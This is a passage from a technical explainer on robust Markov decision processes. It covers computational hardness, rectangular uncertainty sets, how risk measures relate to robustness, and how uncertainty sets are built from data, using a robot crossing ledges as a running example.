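
Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues that uses a well-known NP-hard problem. Given a map of $n$ towns connected by one-way roads, is there a round trip that visits every town exactly once? Such a trip is a *Hamiltonian cycle*. The proof turns this question into one about a robust MDP:

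1. Each town is a state. The agent has no choices, so there is only one policy. It starts in its home town and earns 1 whenever it is there and 0 elsewhere.
2. The opponent chooses the probability of taking each road. As usual, the probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1. The probabilities of the roads into each town must also add up to 1, and this links the states.
3. The opponent wants to keep the agent away from home. Because of the extra constraint, the agent visits all the towns on its rounds equally often in the long run, so it takes at most $n$ steps on average to return home.
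4. Variation in the return time only helps the agent. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that comes after 4 or 6 steps with equal probability has an average weight of 0.594, compared with 0.590 for one that always comes after 5. The expected return is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and it equals this bound only if the agent returns after exactly $n$ steps every time.
5. The opponent can arrange this only if the map has a Hamiltonian cycle.

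For five towns and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 2.44. Anyone who could compute the worst-case return could therefore tell whether the cycle exists by checking whether the result is at least 2.44. The problem is hard even though the opponent's set is convex and defined by simple linear constraints. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) adds that, with no assumptions on the set, even approximating the worst-case value is NP-hard.

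These results concern the hardest cases, so a particular linked set may still be easy to handle. In the example of the two ledges in the wind, a single unknown number determines all the uncertain probabilities, so the planner can check each plan across that number's range.

### Which sets allow planning one state at a time

In *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025) call a set tractable if the worst-case Bellman equation gives the correct worst-case return of a policy for all rewards, all discount factors below 1 and all starting distributions. They prove that a compact convex set is tractable if and only if it is s-rectangular.

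The case $\gamma = 0$, where only the first step counts, shows why. The Bellman equation assumes that the opponent can choose the worst distribution in every state at once. For this to hold under every reward function, the set must always contain a table that combines those worst cases. A convex set can only guarantee this if it includes all combinations of the states' distributions. Grand-Clément's notes extend the result to compact sets that aren't convex, which must become s-rectangular once all blends of their members are added.

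"Tractable" has a narrow meaning here, so the theorem doesn't rule out a different algorithm that solves a particular linked set quickly. The Bellman equation can also still give the right answer for some reward functions, as it does for the two wet ledges.

### Shared factors

The theorem requires the equation to work for rewards that depend on the next state. Without this requirement more sets qualify, including *r-rectangular* sets. In these, every transition distribution is a mixture of $r$ shared profiles, or factors:

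$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(s,a)\, w_i(s').$$

The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known, while the opponent chooses each profile $w_i$ from its own set. For example, a machine's next condition might follow either a "normal wear" or a "heavy wear" profile. The heavy wear profile might apply 10% of the time under gentle use and 50% under hard use, but the engineer doesn't know exactly how heavy wear changes the machine's condition.

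If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the opponent does the most harm by shifting each profile towards the next states with the lowest values. The same shift is worst for every state and action, so the worst cases never conflict and the Bellman equation is exact.

For the same reason, however, the links don't make the planner less cautious. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the worst-case value is the same as for the larger rectangular set that ignores the links, and remark that "non-rectangularity appears useless". This applies to every set that qualifies only under the weaker requirement. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of a set that is s-rectangular in some states and uses shared factors in the rest.

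If rewards do depend on the next state, the links can matter, but planning becomes hard again. The guessing game is such a case, with the single profile $(p, 1-p)$. Grand-Clément proves, with help from ChatGPT in finding the proof, that evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even with one profile.

In that proof, the opponent chooses one probability distribution over a group of people, and each step draws a person from it. The agent earns a reward of 1 unless the last two people drawn are friends. The opponent's best choice is to spread the probability evenly over the largest circle of mutual friends. The agent then earns a reward only when the same person is drawn twice in a row. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the worst-case return is 1 divided by the size of that circle. Computing this return therefore gives the size of the largest circle, which is NP-hard to find.

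### Limits on how much can go wrong at once

Other compromises limit the opponent directly. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the probabilities normally equal the nominal ones, and the opponent can deviate from them at most $k$ times in a run. The planner adds the number of remaining deviations, $j$, to the state. For $j \ge 1$ the equation is

$$v(s,j) = \max_a \min\Bigl\{ \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\bigl[r + \gamma v(s',j)\bigr],\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\bigl[r + \gamma v(s',j-1)\bigr] \Bigr\},$$

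where $\hat{P}$ is the nominal model and $r$ stands for $r(s,a,s')$. The first term is the value if the opponent saves its deviation, and the second is the value if it uses one. At $j = 0$ only the nominal model remains. The model has $k + 1$ copies of each state, so planning stays feasible for small $k$.

Suppose the fall rate is normally 2% but can rise to 4% on at most one of the two ledges. A rectangular planner has to allow for 4% on both, so it takes the path twice and guarantees 12. A planner that accounts for the limit of one ledge takes the first ledge and guarantees 13.1. If that ledge had the higher rate, the planner also takes the second ledge, which must then be at 2%. Otherwise it takes the path.

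This policy requires the robot to know whether the first ledge was at 2% or 4%, which it can't tell from crossing safely. Grand-Clément questions this assumption, since an agent normally sees only which state comes next. In this example the robot doesn't need the information, because taking the ledge twice also guarantees 13.1. In general, though, an agent that can't see the deviations may have a lower guarantee than the equation gives.

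*k-rectangular* sets generalise this idea to runs with a fixed number of steps in which the agent visits each state at most once. The agent again sees the opponent's past choices. For any group of states still to come, those choices can leave at most $k$ different sets of possible probabilities. An s-rectangular set has $k = 1$, because past choices don't restrict later ones. If the ledges are either both dry, with a fall rate of 1%, or both wet, with a rate of 5%, then $k = 3$, since the second ledge may be known to be dry, known to be wet, or still unknown. If the shared fall rate can instead be any number between 1% and 5%, there are infinitely many possibilities, so no finite $k$ is enough.

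A designer can also give the opponent a single error budget for the whole table of probabilities. The $L_p$ distance between two tables is the $p$-th root of the sum of their absolute differences, each raised to the power $p$. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest absolute difference. With a nominal fall rate of 2% on each ledge and a total $L_1$ budget of 0.04, the opponent can add two percentage points to one ledge or split them between the two ledges. As before, taking the ledge twice guarantees 13.1.

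This approach assumes that a large error in one place leaves less room for errors elsewhere. Grand-Clément and colleagues use the $L_1$ version as an example of a non-rectangular set, which means the Bellman equation can't be exact for all rewards. With $L_\infty$, the set is rectangular because an error in one state doesn't reduce the error allowed in another.

### How long planning takes with rectangular sets

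Much of the research on robust MDPs and their applications has focused on (s,a)-rectangular sets, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026). For these, value iteration finds an approximate answer in polynomial time if the discount factor and the required precision are fixed. Recent work asks how hard it is to get an exact answer to the question of whether some policy has a worst-case return of at least a given threshold. The results use four complexity classes, each of which contains the one before it:

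| Class | Problems in it |
|---|---|
| P | An algorithm can solve them in polynomial time |
| NP | An algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time |
| ∃ℝ | One can efficiently rewrite them as the question of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers |
| PSPACE | An algorithm can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

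Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies sets described by linear inequalities. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, a single linear program can evaluate a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, so evaluation is in P. The threshold question is then in NP, since such a policy is short enough to write down and check. For s-rectangular sets, the best policy may need random choices with irrational probabilities, and Pérez shows only that the question is in PSPACE.

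Pérez also shows that the threshold question is at least as hard as solving *parity games*, in which two players move a token around a graph forever and the winner depends on the numbers it passes. The known algorithms for these games take slightly more than polynomial time, and Pérez says that whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is a long-standing open question.

This obstacle disappears if the discount factor $\gamma$ is fixed in advance, because robust policy iteration then takes polynomial time. The upper bound on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than $1/(1-\gamma)$. In a model with ten states, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about 13.

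In *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) consider (s,a)-rectangular sets with a separate $L_p$ ball for each state and action. For $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ balls and a fixed discount factor, they prove that policy iteration is *strongly polynomial*: the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have.

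For $p = 2, 3$ and so on, exact answers are harder to compute because they involve roots. For example, the earlier action with next-state values of 10, 6 and 0 has an expected value of 8.2, and its worst-case value over an $L_2$ ball of radius 0.1 is $8.2 - 0.1\sqrt{152/3}$, or about 7.49. With many states, comparing a value with a threshold can require deciding whether a sum of such roots exceeds a given whole number. The sum and the whole number may be extremely close, so it is unclear how many digits the comparison needs.

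Asadi and colleagues prove that the threshold question is at least as hard as this root-sum problem and that it belongs to ∃ℝ. They say the square-root version of the root-sum problem has been open since 1976 and is not known to be in NP. The difficulty matters little to a planner that can accept a small error, because value iteration still approximates the answer.

Asadi and colleagues also counted the rounds that policy iteration needs in practice, using exact fractions and up to 256 states. On four standard problems (a gridworld, inventory management, machine replacement and randomly generated MDPs), the counts stayed in the low double digits. On a fifth, a long chain designed to be slow, the count grew in proportion to the number of states. All the counts were several orders of magnitude below the theoretical limit. The main results use a discount factor of only 0.5, although they report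 similar trends at other values.

The fastest solver described here, from *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024), handles much larger models. It treats the problem as a game in which the agent and the opponent take turns. An earlier approach lists every corner of each uncertainty set as a separate move for the opponent. With 20 next states, each with a probability between 0 and 10%, there are 184,756 corners. The new solver instead calculates the opponent's best move as needed.

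When rewards are undiscounted, value iteration may stop too early. For the robot waiting for a lift that has a 1% chance of arriving at each step, the remaining error is about a hundred times the latest change, so a program that stops when the change falls below 0.01 is still off by about 1. Meggendorfer and colleagues also address this problem, giving a guaranteed limit on the error at any time during the calculation when the possible next states are known and only their probabilities are uncertain.

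They tested the solver on small examples from earlier work and on MDPs from established benchmark collections, to which they added uncertainty sets. It was several orders of magnitude faster than existing tools and could solve models with a million states in under a minute. But it requires (s,a)-rectangular sets, so it would still plan for a 5% fall rate on both windy ledges.

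## Are risk aversion and robustness the same thing?

A robot that avoids a ledge may be averse to a known 2% risk of falling, or it may be risk-neutral but guard against the possibility that the true risk is higher. An observer can't tell which from the choice alone. For many risk measures, the score of a gamble equals its expected return under the worst probabilities in some set around the nominal ones, sometimes with a penalty term added. Risk aversion is therefore often mathematically equivalent to robustness, but the two still differ in what they protect against and in how they should respond to new data.

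### Exponential utility

Let $p$ be the nominal probabilities of the possible outcomes and $q$ any alternative to them. The certainty equivalent under exponential utility can then be written as

$$\mathrm{CE}_\beta(G) = \min_q \Bigl\{ \mathbb{E}_q[G] + \frac{1}{\beta}\, D(q \,\|\, p) \Bigr\},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The imagined opponent may choose any $q$, but it pays the agent for moving away from $p$. The larger $\beta$ is, the less it pays.

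The proof is short. Let $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-\beta G}]$, and let $q^*$ be the distribution that gives each outcome the probability $p\,e^{-\beta G}/Z$. Substituting $q^*$ into the definition of the divergence gives, for every $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[G] + \frac{1}{\beta} D(q \,\|\, p) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z + \frac{1}{\beta} D(q \,\|\, q^*).$$

The first term on the right is the certainty equivalent. The second is never negative and is zero when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the opponent's best choice.

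On the last ledge with $\beta = 0.01$, $q^*$ raises the chance of a fall from 2% to about 5.8%. With that chance of a fall, the expected return is 3.65 and the penalty is 2.42, for a total of 6.07, as calculated earlier.

$q^*$ has the same form as the worst distribution in a KL ball. A robust planner with a ball of radius 0.0242 would also assume a fall rate of 5.8%. It would value the ledge at 3.65 and take the path, which is worth 6. The agent with exponential utility adds the penalty back, values the ledge at 6.07 and takes it. The same pessimistic probabilities can therefore lead to different decisions.

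Entropic value at risk (EVaR) has no such penalty. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives it as the lowest expected return over all $q$ in the KL ball $D(q \,\|\, p) \le -\log \alpha$. At $\alpha = 5\%$ the radius is about 3.0, which is enough to raise the chance of a fall on the last ledge to 87% and explains the very low EVaR of −85.

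### Conditional value at risk

For CVaR, the opponent pays nothing but faces a limit on each outcome:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_q \Bigl\{ \mathbb{E}_q[G] \;:\; q(\omega) \le \frac{p(\omega)}{\alpha} \text{ for every outcome } \omega \Bigr\}.$$

The opponent can multiply each outcome's probability by at most $1/\alpha$. It does the most harm by raising the probability of the worst outcome to this limit, then that of the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The expected return is then the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes.

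At $\alpha = 5\%$ the factor is 20, so the chance of a fall on the last ledge rises from 2% to 40%. The expected return is $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 100 = -34$, as before.

For a single ledge, CVaR with a suitable $\alpha$ reproduces the robust planner exactly. When the fall rate was known to lie between 1% and 5%, the worst-case value was 4.5. CVaR at 40% gives the same value because it allows the 2% fall rate to grow by a factor of 2.5, to 5%. For the range from 1% to 3%, the matching level is two thirds, and both methods give 6.7.

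Both formulas, like a KL ball, exclude outcomes with zero nominal probability. Risk aversion can therefore protect against a risk that the model underestimates, but not against one that it leaves out.

### A fresh budget at every step

Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012), extends these formulas from single gambles to MDPs with a fixed number of steps. Suppose the agent applies CVaR afresh at every step. Putting the formula for CVaR into its Bellman equation gives

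$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{q \,\le\, P(\cdot \mid s,a)/\alpha}\; \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\,\bigr].$$

This is the Bellman equation of a robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains every distribution in which no transition probability exceeds $1/\alpha$ times its nominal value. The set is rectangular, since the opponent can choose separately for each state and action. The two agents therefore have the same best actions in every state.

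This also gives a clearer meaning to step-by-step CVaR. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* (Delage, 2025) notes that its scores can be hard to interpret. In robust terms, the score is the expected return when an opponent may multiply any transition probability by up to $1/\alpha$ at every step. In the earlier example of ten jobs that each fail with probability 5%, a factor of 20 makes every failure certain, which is why the score was −100.

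Osogami finds a single parameter $\alpha$ too inflexible. If $\alpha$ is small, the agent ignores good outcomes altogether. At 1%, for example, the opponent can make a fall from the ledge certain. Osogami therefore also allows weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. An equal mix of the expected return and CVaR at 1% treats the chance of a fall as 51%, so a successful crossing still counts. Each mixture also corresponds to a robust MDP.

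For exponential utility, the corresponding opponent pays a KL penalty at every step. With $\beta = 0.01$ and the plan of taking the ledge twice, it raises the fall rate to 6.1% on the first ledge and 5.8% on the second. The first figure is higher because an early fall also forfeits the second reward. Adding up the expected return and the penalties gives 11.78, the certainty equivalent of the whole run. (The paper prints the weight on the penalty as the risk parameter itself. It should be the inverse, since otherwise greater risk aversion would make distortions more expensive.)

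### One budget for the whole run

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, give a robust interpretation of CVaR for the total return. The opponent may again multiply transition probabilities by factors, but the product of these factors along any possible run can't exceed $1/\alpha$. They prove that the lowest expected return the opponent can force equals the CVaR of the total return. In general, the opponent needs to know the history of the run to do this.

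Chow and colleagues describe this budget as much less conservative than a fresh one at every step, because the worst can't happen every time. This is true of the ten jobs, where a single factor of 20 for the whole run gives a score of about 55 instead of −100. But the two ledges are an exception, as their earlier scores showed. The table shows how each opponent arrives at its score for the plan of taking the ledge twice, at $\alpha = 5\%$:

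| Outcome | Return | Nominal probability | One budget of 20 per run | A factor of up to 20 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall on the first ledge | −100 | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| Fall on the second ledge | −90 | 1.96% | 39.2% | 24% |
| No fall | 20 | 96.04% | 20.8% | 36% |
| Expected return | | 15.44 | −71.1 | −54.4 |

When the single-budget opponent raises the chance of a fall on the first ledge to 40%, the chance of a safe crossing drops from 98% to 60%, a factor of 0.61. After a safe crossing, this opponent can therefore multiply the next probability by up to 32.7, because $0.61 \times 32.7 \approx 20$. The opponent with a fresh budget can multiply a probability by at most 20 each time and can't carry over what it didn't use.

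Chow and colleagues use this budget to plan. They add the current risk level $y$ to the state, starting at $y = \alpha$, so that $1/y$ is the budget that remains. Written for rewards, their equation is

$$V(s,y) = \max_a \min_{\xi}\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, V\bigl(s',\, y\,\xi(s')\bigr)\,\bigr].$$

Here $\xi(s')$ is the factor that multiplies the probability of next state $s'$. It lies between 0 and $1/y$, and the distorted probabilities must add up to 1. After a safe crossing of the first ledge, the risk level $y$ falls from 5% to about 3.1%, where $1/y$ is the factor of 32.7. Since $y$ can take any value between 0 and 1, $V$ is computed on a grid of risk levels and interpolated between them.

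They tested the method in a simulated landscape with 3,312 free cells and 80 obstacles. Each move adds a penalty of 1 and goes in a random direction with probability 5%. A collision adds a penalty of 40 and ends the run. They planned on one map, then ran the policies 400 times on maps where each obstacle had a 50% chance of having moved by one cell. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times, and the cautious policy ($\alpha = 11\%$) failed only 5 times. On successful runs, the average total penalty was 18.9 for the cautious policy and 18.1 for the risk-neutral one.

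This is a large gain with little downside. The cautious policy probably did well because it stayed farther from obstacles. The equivalence doesn't explain the gain, because an obstacle that moves into a free cell makes possible a collision that had zero probability on the original map, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

### Why this method can miss the best policy

Chow and colleagues claimed that solving their equation gives the optimal policy, up to an error that shrinks as the grid becomes finer. Eight years later, Hau and colleagues showed that this method can fail to find the optimal policy no matter how fine the grid is.

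In their counterexample, a run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always returns 10. In state 1, the agent can accept a sure 0 or take a gamble with a 40% chance of returning −50 and a 60% chance of returning 100. The agent aims to maximise CVaR at 50%, the average return over the worst half of runs.

If the agent accepts the sure 0, the worst half consists of the runs that start in state 1, and the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so the CVaR is −14. The best policy is therefore to accept the 0. But the method of carrying the risk level computes a value of 4, which no policy can achieve.

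The opponent's first decision is how much probability to give to state 1. At this risk level it can choose anything from 0 to 100%, and what remains of its budget affects the gamble. Three of its options are enough to show the problem:

| Probability given to state 1 | Value if the agent accepts 0 | Value if the agent gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | −14 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 |

In the equation, the agent's later choice may depend on the risk level, which reveals what the opponent has done. The agent can then pick the better value in each row, so the opponent's best choice is the middle row, which gives 4. A real policy must fix one action first, and the opponent then picks the lowest value in that action's column, which is 0 for one action and −14 for the other. At the middle row's risk level, the two actions look equally good, so the planner might well choose the gamble.

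The error is dangerous because the method overestimates the true value. Hau and colleagues list several later papers that relied on the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failure to the gap between the true CVaR of a policy that depends on the risk level and the value the planner assigns to it.

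The robust interpretation of CVaR itself survives, since it concerns a fixed policy. So does the use of the risk level to evaluate such a policy. Hau and colleagues also examine EVaR and *value at risk* (VaR), which is the return at the upper edge of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. They find the following for methods that carry the risk level as a state:

| Measure | Evaluating a fixed policy | Finding the best policy |
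|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Correct | Can fail |
| EVaR | Correct with a new formula; an earlier one gives values that are too high | Can fail |
| VaR | Correct | Correct |

VaR works because its formula takes a maximum over the ways to divide the risk level, where CVaR's takes a minimum. The agent also maximizes when it chooses an action, and the order of two maxima doesn't matter. For safety, however, VaR is the least useful of the three. At the 5% level, VaR on the last ledge is 10, because a fall has a probability of only 2% and so doesn't affect it.

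Bäuerle and Ott's older method for CVaR, which tracks the collected reward instead, doesn't rely on the faulty step. Neither does planning for EVaR through exponential utility.

### What more data should change

Chow and colleagues propose CVaR as a single framework for both chance and model error. But evidence should affect caution about chance and caution about model error differently. Suppose the engineer first sees 2 falls in 100 crossings, then 20,000 in a million. A robust planner might start with a range of 1% to 5%, value the last ledge at 4.5 and take the path instead. With the larger sample, the range shrinks to almost exactly 2%, the ledge is worth 7.8 and the robot takes the ledge.

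An agent that maximises CVaR at 40% also starts at 4.5, but it stays there because its estimate remains 2% and its factor remains 2.5. This is right if the owner cares about the outcome of a single run, since knowing the probability of a fall precisely doesn't make the fall less harmful. But if the designer chose 40% to allow for estimation error, the agent is guarding against an error that has almost disappeared.

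A limit set by a fixed factor doesn't match statistical error well either. If the robot fell on 2 of 100 crossings, a factor of 2.5 raises the probability of a fall from 2% to 5%, which is plausible. If it fell on 50, the same factor would allow a fall to be certain, which the 50 safe crossings rule out.

The same protection also can't fully cover both chance and model uncertainty, so an agent that is averse to both has to allow for each. CVaR at 5% values the last ledge at −34 if the fall rate is exactly 2%. If the rate may be as high as 3%, the guaranteed CVaR is only −56, because the factor of 20 turns 3% into 60%.

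### Treating both kinds of uncertainty

In *RASR*, Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) start from a probability distribution over possible models, which an engineer could derive from data. They apply the same risk measure first to the return under each model, then to the resulting scores across models. They warn that this combination doesn't generally reduce to a robust MDP. The known equivalence requires a risk measure that permits planning one step at a time, which rules out CVaR and EVaR of the total return.

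Exponential utility simplifies the problem because the agent can average the transition probabilities over all the models and plan as if that average were known to be correct. If the fall rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the agent plans with 2%. The same shortcut works for EVaR.

This simplification depends on assuming that a new model is drawn independently at every step. The assumption makes no difference for a single crossing, because the overall chance of a fall is 2% either way. But if a thousand robots each cross a ledge with the same unknown rate, about 10 or about 30 of them will fall. If the rate is redrawn for every crossing, the number will almost always be close to 20. The assumption removes the shared error that makes model uncertainty dangerous over many runs. Hau and colleagues say they chose it because it makes the problem easier to optimise, and they leave the case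 of a fixed unknown model to future work.

Rigter instead assumes one fixed true model and a prior distribution over what it might be. The agent's state includes its current beliefs about the model, which it updates after every transition, making the problem a Bayes-adaptive MDP. The agent maximises the CVaR of its total return, which is uncertain both because transitions are random and because the true model is unknown.

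This approach responds correctly to data. Suppose the fall rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, so the robot initially estimates a 5.5% chance of a fall. After 20 safe crossings, the probability that the rate is 10% drops to about 13%, and the estimate drops to about 2.2%. With enough evidence, the robot learns the fall rate, and only its aversion to chance remains.

The disadvantages are that the designer has to supply a prior and that the space of possible beliefs is very large, so Rigter searches it approximately by sampling possible futures. The method also relies on carrying the risk level, an idea that Hau and colleagues say the underlying 2021 paper extended to this setting without proof. Their counterexample means the method is not guaranteed to find the best policy, even with unlimited computation.

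*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) applies risk aversion only to model uncertainty. At every transition, the method takes the expected value under each possible model, then applies a risk measure such as CVaR across those values. If the fall rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, CVaR at 50% keeps only the worse model, so the last ledge is worth 6.7. If the rate is known to be 2%, the ledge is worth its expected value of 7.8, with no extra penalty for the risk that a single robot falls.

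They do the same for a separate safety cost, whose expected total must stay below a limit. They prove that the whole problem is equivalent to planning for the worst among certain reweighted distributions over models. The equivalence requires the uncertainty to be independent across states and actions, which is again a form of rectangularity. They also treat the uncertainty as irreducible, for instance because conditions at deployment are unknown, so the agent doesn't become less cautious as it gathers data. But the method can learn from a single training environment and doesn't need to search explicitly for the worst case.

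Planning with one value per state often requires applying the risk measure afresh at every step. Benyamine and colleagues ask which risk measures over models still allow such planning when applied to the expected return of the whole run. They consider measures that depend only on the distribution of that expected return and never fall when it improves under every model. Only the worst case and the best case qualify if the true model is fixed, and the average also qualifies if the model is redrawn at every step. CVaR, VaR and exponential utility fail under either assumption.

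A small example from their paper shows why even the average fails for a fixed model. A process earns 1 per step until it ends, and it continues at each step with an unknown probability, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the average value is 1.33 if the probability is redrawn at every step, but 1.39 if it is fixed. In the fixed case, a process that has continued once probably has a high chance of continuing again, and a single value for the state can't include that information.

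Ordinary dynamic programming therefore does not work for any risk measure of this kind that lies between the worst case and the average. A designer who wants such a compromise has to add information to the state, apply the measure separately at every step, or use another kind of algorithm, such as a policy gradient method.

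## How is an uncertainty set built from data?

Probabilities estimated from counts, such as a 2% fall rate from 2 falls in 100 crossings, are right on average. But a planner that uses them in an ordinary MDP tends to overestimate how well its chosen policy will do. An uncertainty set allows for this error by including all the probabilities reasonably consistent with the counts.

### Why planning on estimates is too optimistic

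Mannor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has one state and two actions, both with an average reward of zero. The planner estimates each average from a sample and picks the action with the higher estimate. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is above zero on average, so the planner tends to overestimate the reward.

The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose an engineer tests ten ledges 100 times each, and all ten have a true fall rate of 2%. The chance that at least one shows no falls is 76%. When that happens, the planner picks such a ledge and estimates its value at 10, although its true value is 7.8. Over many such tests, the planner's estimate for the ledge it picks averages about 9.7.

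In the mail-order data, this bias was small for the firm's existing policy. The estimates from 250 segments averaged $28.65 per customer, compared with $28.54 from the full data. The bias was much larger when Mannor and colleagues searched for the best policy using about 1.6 million observations. On average, the predicted value of that policy exceeded its value on fresh data by about $2.10, or 6.3% of the true optimum of $33.59. This error is large compared with the $5.05 the firm could gain by switching from its existing policy to the best one.

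Their remedy is to choose the policy on one part of the data and evaluate it on the rest. This removes the bias from the prediction, but the policy is still chosen using flawed estimates, and they have no remedy for that. Holding back more data makes the evaluation more precise but the policy worse.

A robust planner reduces the effect of lucky estimates while it plans by giving actions with little data wide ranges of probabilities. If the true probabilities lie in the uncertainty set, every policy's worst-case value is a lower limit on its true value. This holds even for the policy the planner picks because it looks best.

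### From counts to a range

For a single probability, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an interval that is valid for any sample size. After 2 falls in 100 crossings, the 95% interval for the fall rate runs from about 0.2% to 7.0%. The upper end is the rate at which two or fewer falls would have a 2.5% probability, and the lower end is the rate at which two or more falls would have that probability. At a fall rate of 7.0%, the last ledge is worth only 2.3, so a robust robot takes the path.

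If the engineer instead counts 20 falls in 1,000 crossings, the interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The worst-case value is 6.6, and the robot takes the ledge. An ordinary planner would treat the two cases identically because the estimate is 2% in both. If the estimate stays at 2%, the robust planner switches to the ledge after just over 500 crossings.

The guarantee on the policy's value requires the intervals for all of the model's many transition probabilities to contain the true values. If 100 independent intervals each have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 0.6%. The usual correction relies on the *union bound*, which states that the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the probabilities of the individual errors. To keep the total probability of error below $\delta$, the designer divides $\delta$ among the intervals. *Robust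 Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard version, which divides $\delta$ equally among all combinations of state, action and next state.

This makes each interval wider. Suppose the robot can choose from a thousand ledges and has crossed each 1,000 times. To have 95% confidence in all the intervals together, it needs 99.995% confidence in each. For a ledge with 20 falls, the upper end of the interval rises from 3.1% to about 4.4%, and the robot goes back to the path. The increase is modest given that the permitted error per interval is a thousand times smaller.

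### The L1 bound

Instead of a separate interval for each next state, many designers use an L1 ball around the estimated distribution. Its radius usually comes from a bound by Tsachy Weissman and colleagues. With $S$ states and $n$ samples of an action,

$$\Pr\bigl(\lVert P(\cdot \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1 \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le (2^S - 2)\, e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2},$$

where $P$ is the true distribution and $\hat{P}$ the estimate.

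The factor $2^S - 2$ is the number of groups of next states on which two distributions can differ. There are $2^S$ groups in total, but any two distributions agree on the empty group and on the group of all states. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one group. For each group, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap of $\varepsilon/2$ or more to $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$, and the union bound adds these chances up.

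Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, apply the union bound a second time, over all $S$ states and $A$ actions. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every true distribution then lies within its ball if the radius is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2 \log\bigl(2^S \cdot SA/\delta\bigr)}{n}}.$$

The radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as much data. In large models, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of states. The table gives the radius for two actions and $\delta = 5\%$. Two distributions are at most 2 apart, so a set with a radius of 2 or more includes every possible distribution.

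| Samples per state and action | 10 states | 100 states | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The bound holds for any distribution, which makes it loose for many. The ledge has only two outcomes, so the factor $2^S - 2$ is 2. After 20 falls in 1,000 crossings, the bound allows a fall rate of up to 6.3%, twice the exact limit. If the estimate stayed at 2%, the robot would need about 6,900 crossings before it switched to the ledge. Much of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for estimates of small probabilities varying less than estimates near 50%.

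Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, show how much of the radius comes from the number of groups. If the designer knows in advance how the next states rank by value, $S$ can replace $2^S$ in the formula, which reduces the radius from 0.39 to 0.16 with 100 states and 1,000 samples. Designers rarely know the ranking beforehand, and Petrik and Russell use this version mainly to study the limits of such bounds.

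### Likelihood and Bayesian sets

A likelihood-based set contains every distribution under which the observed data would be reasonably probable. Nilim and El Ghaoui use such sets. The likelihood cut-off usually comes from a statistical approximation that becomes exact only as the sample grows. For 2 falls in 100 crossings, the approximate 95% set extends to a fall rate of 6.0%. This set is smaller than the exact interval, but Petrik and Russell object that the approach gives no guarantee for finite samples. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (Russel, 2019) lists a variant by Nilim and El Ghaoui that uses prior information.

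A Bayesian designer starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. Petrik and Russell centre an L1 ball on the posterior average and make it just large enough to hold the required share of the posterior probability. No formula gives the radius, so they draw many distributions from the posterior, sort them by distance from the centre, and choose the smallest radius that contains the required share of them. They again divide $\delta$ among all states and actions.

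For a single ledge with a uniform prior, the sets compare as follows:

| 95% set | Highest fall rate, 2 falls in 100 | Highest fall rate, 20 falls in 1,000 | When the 95% is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
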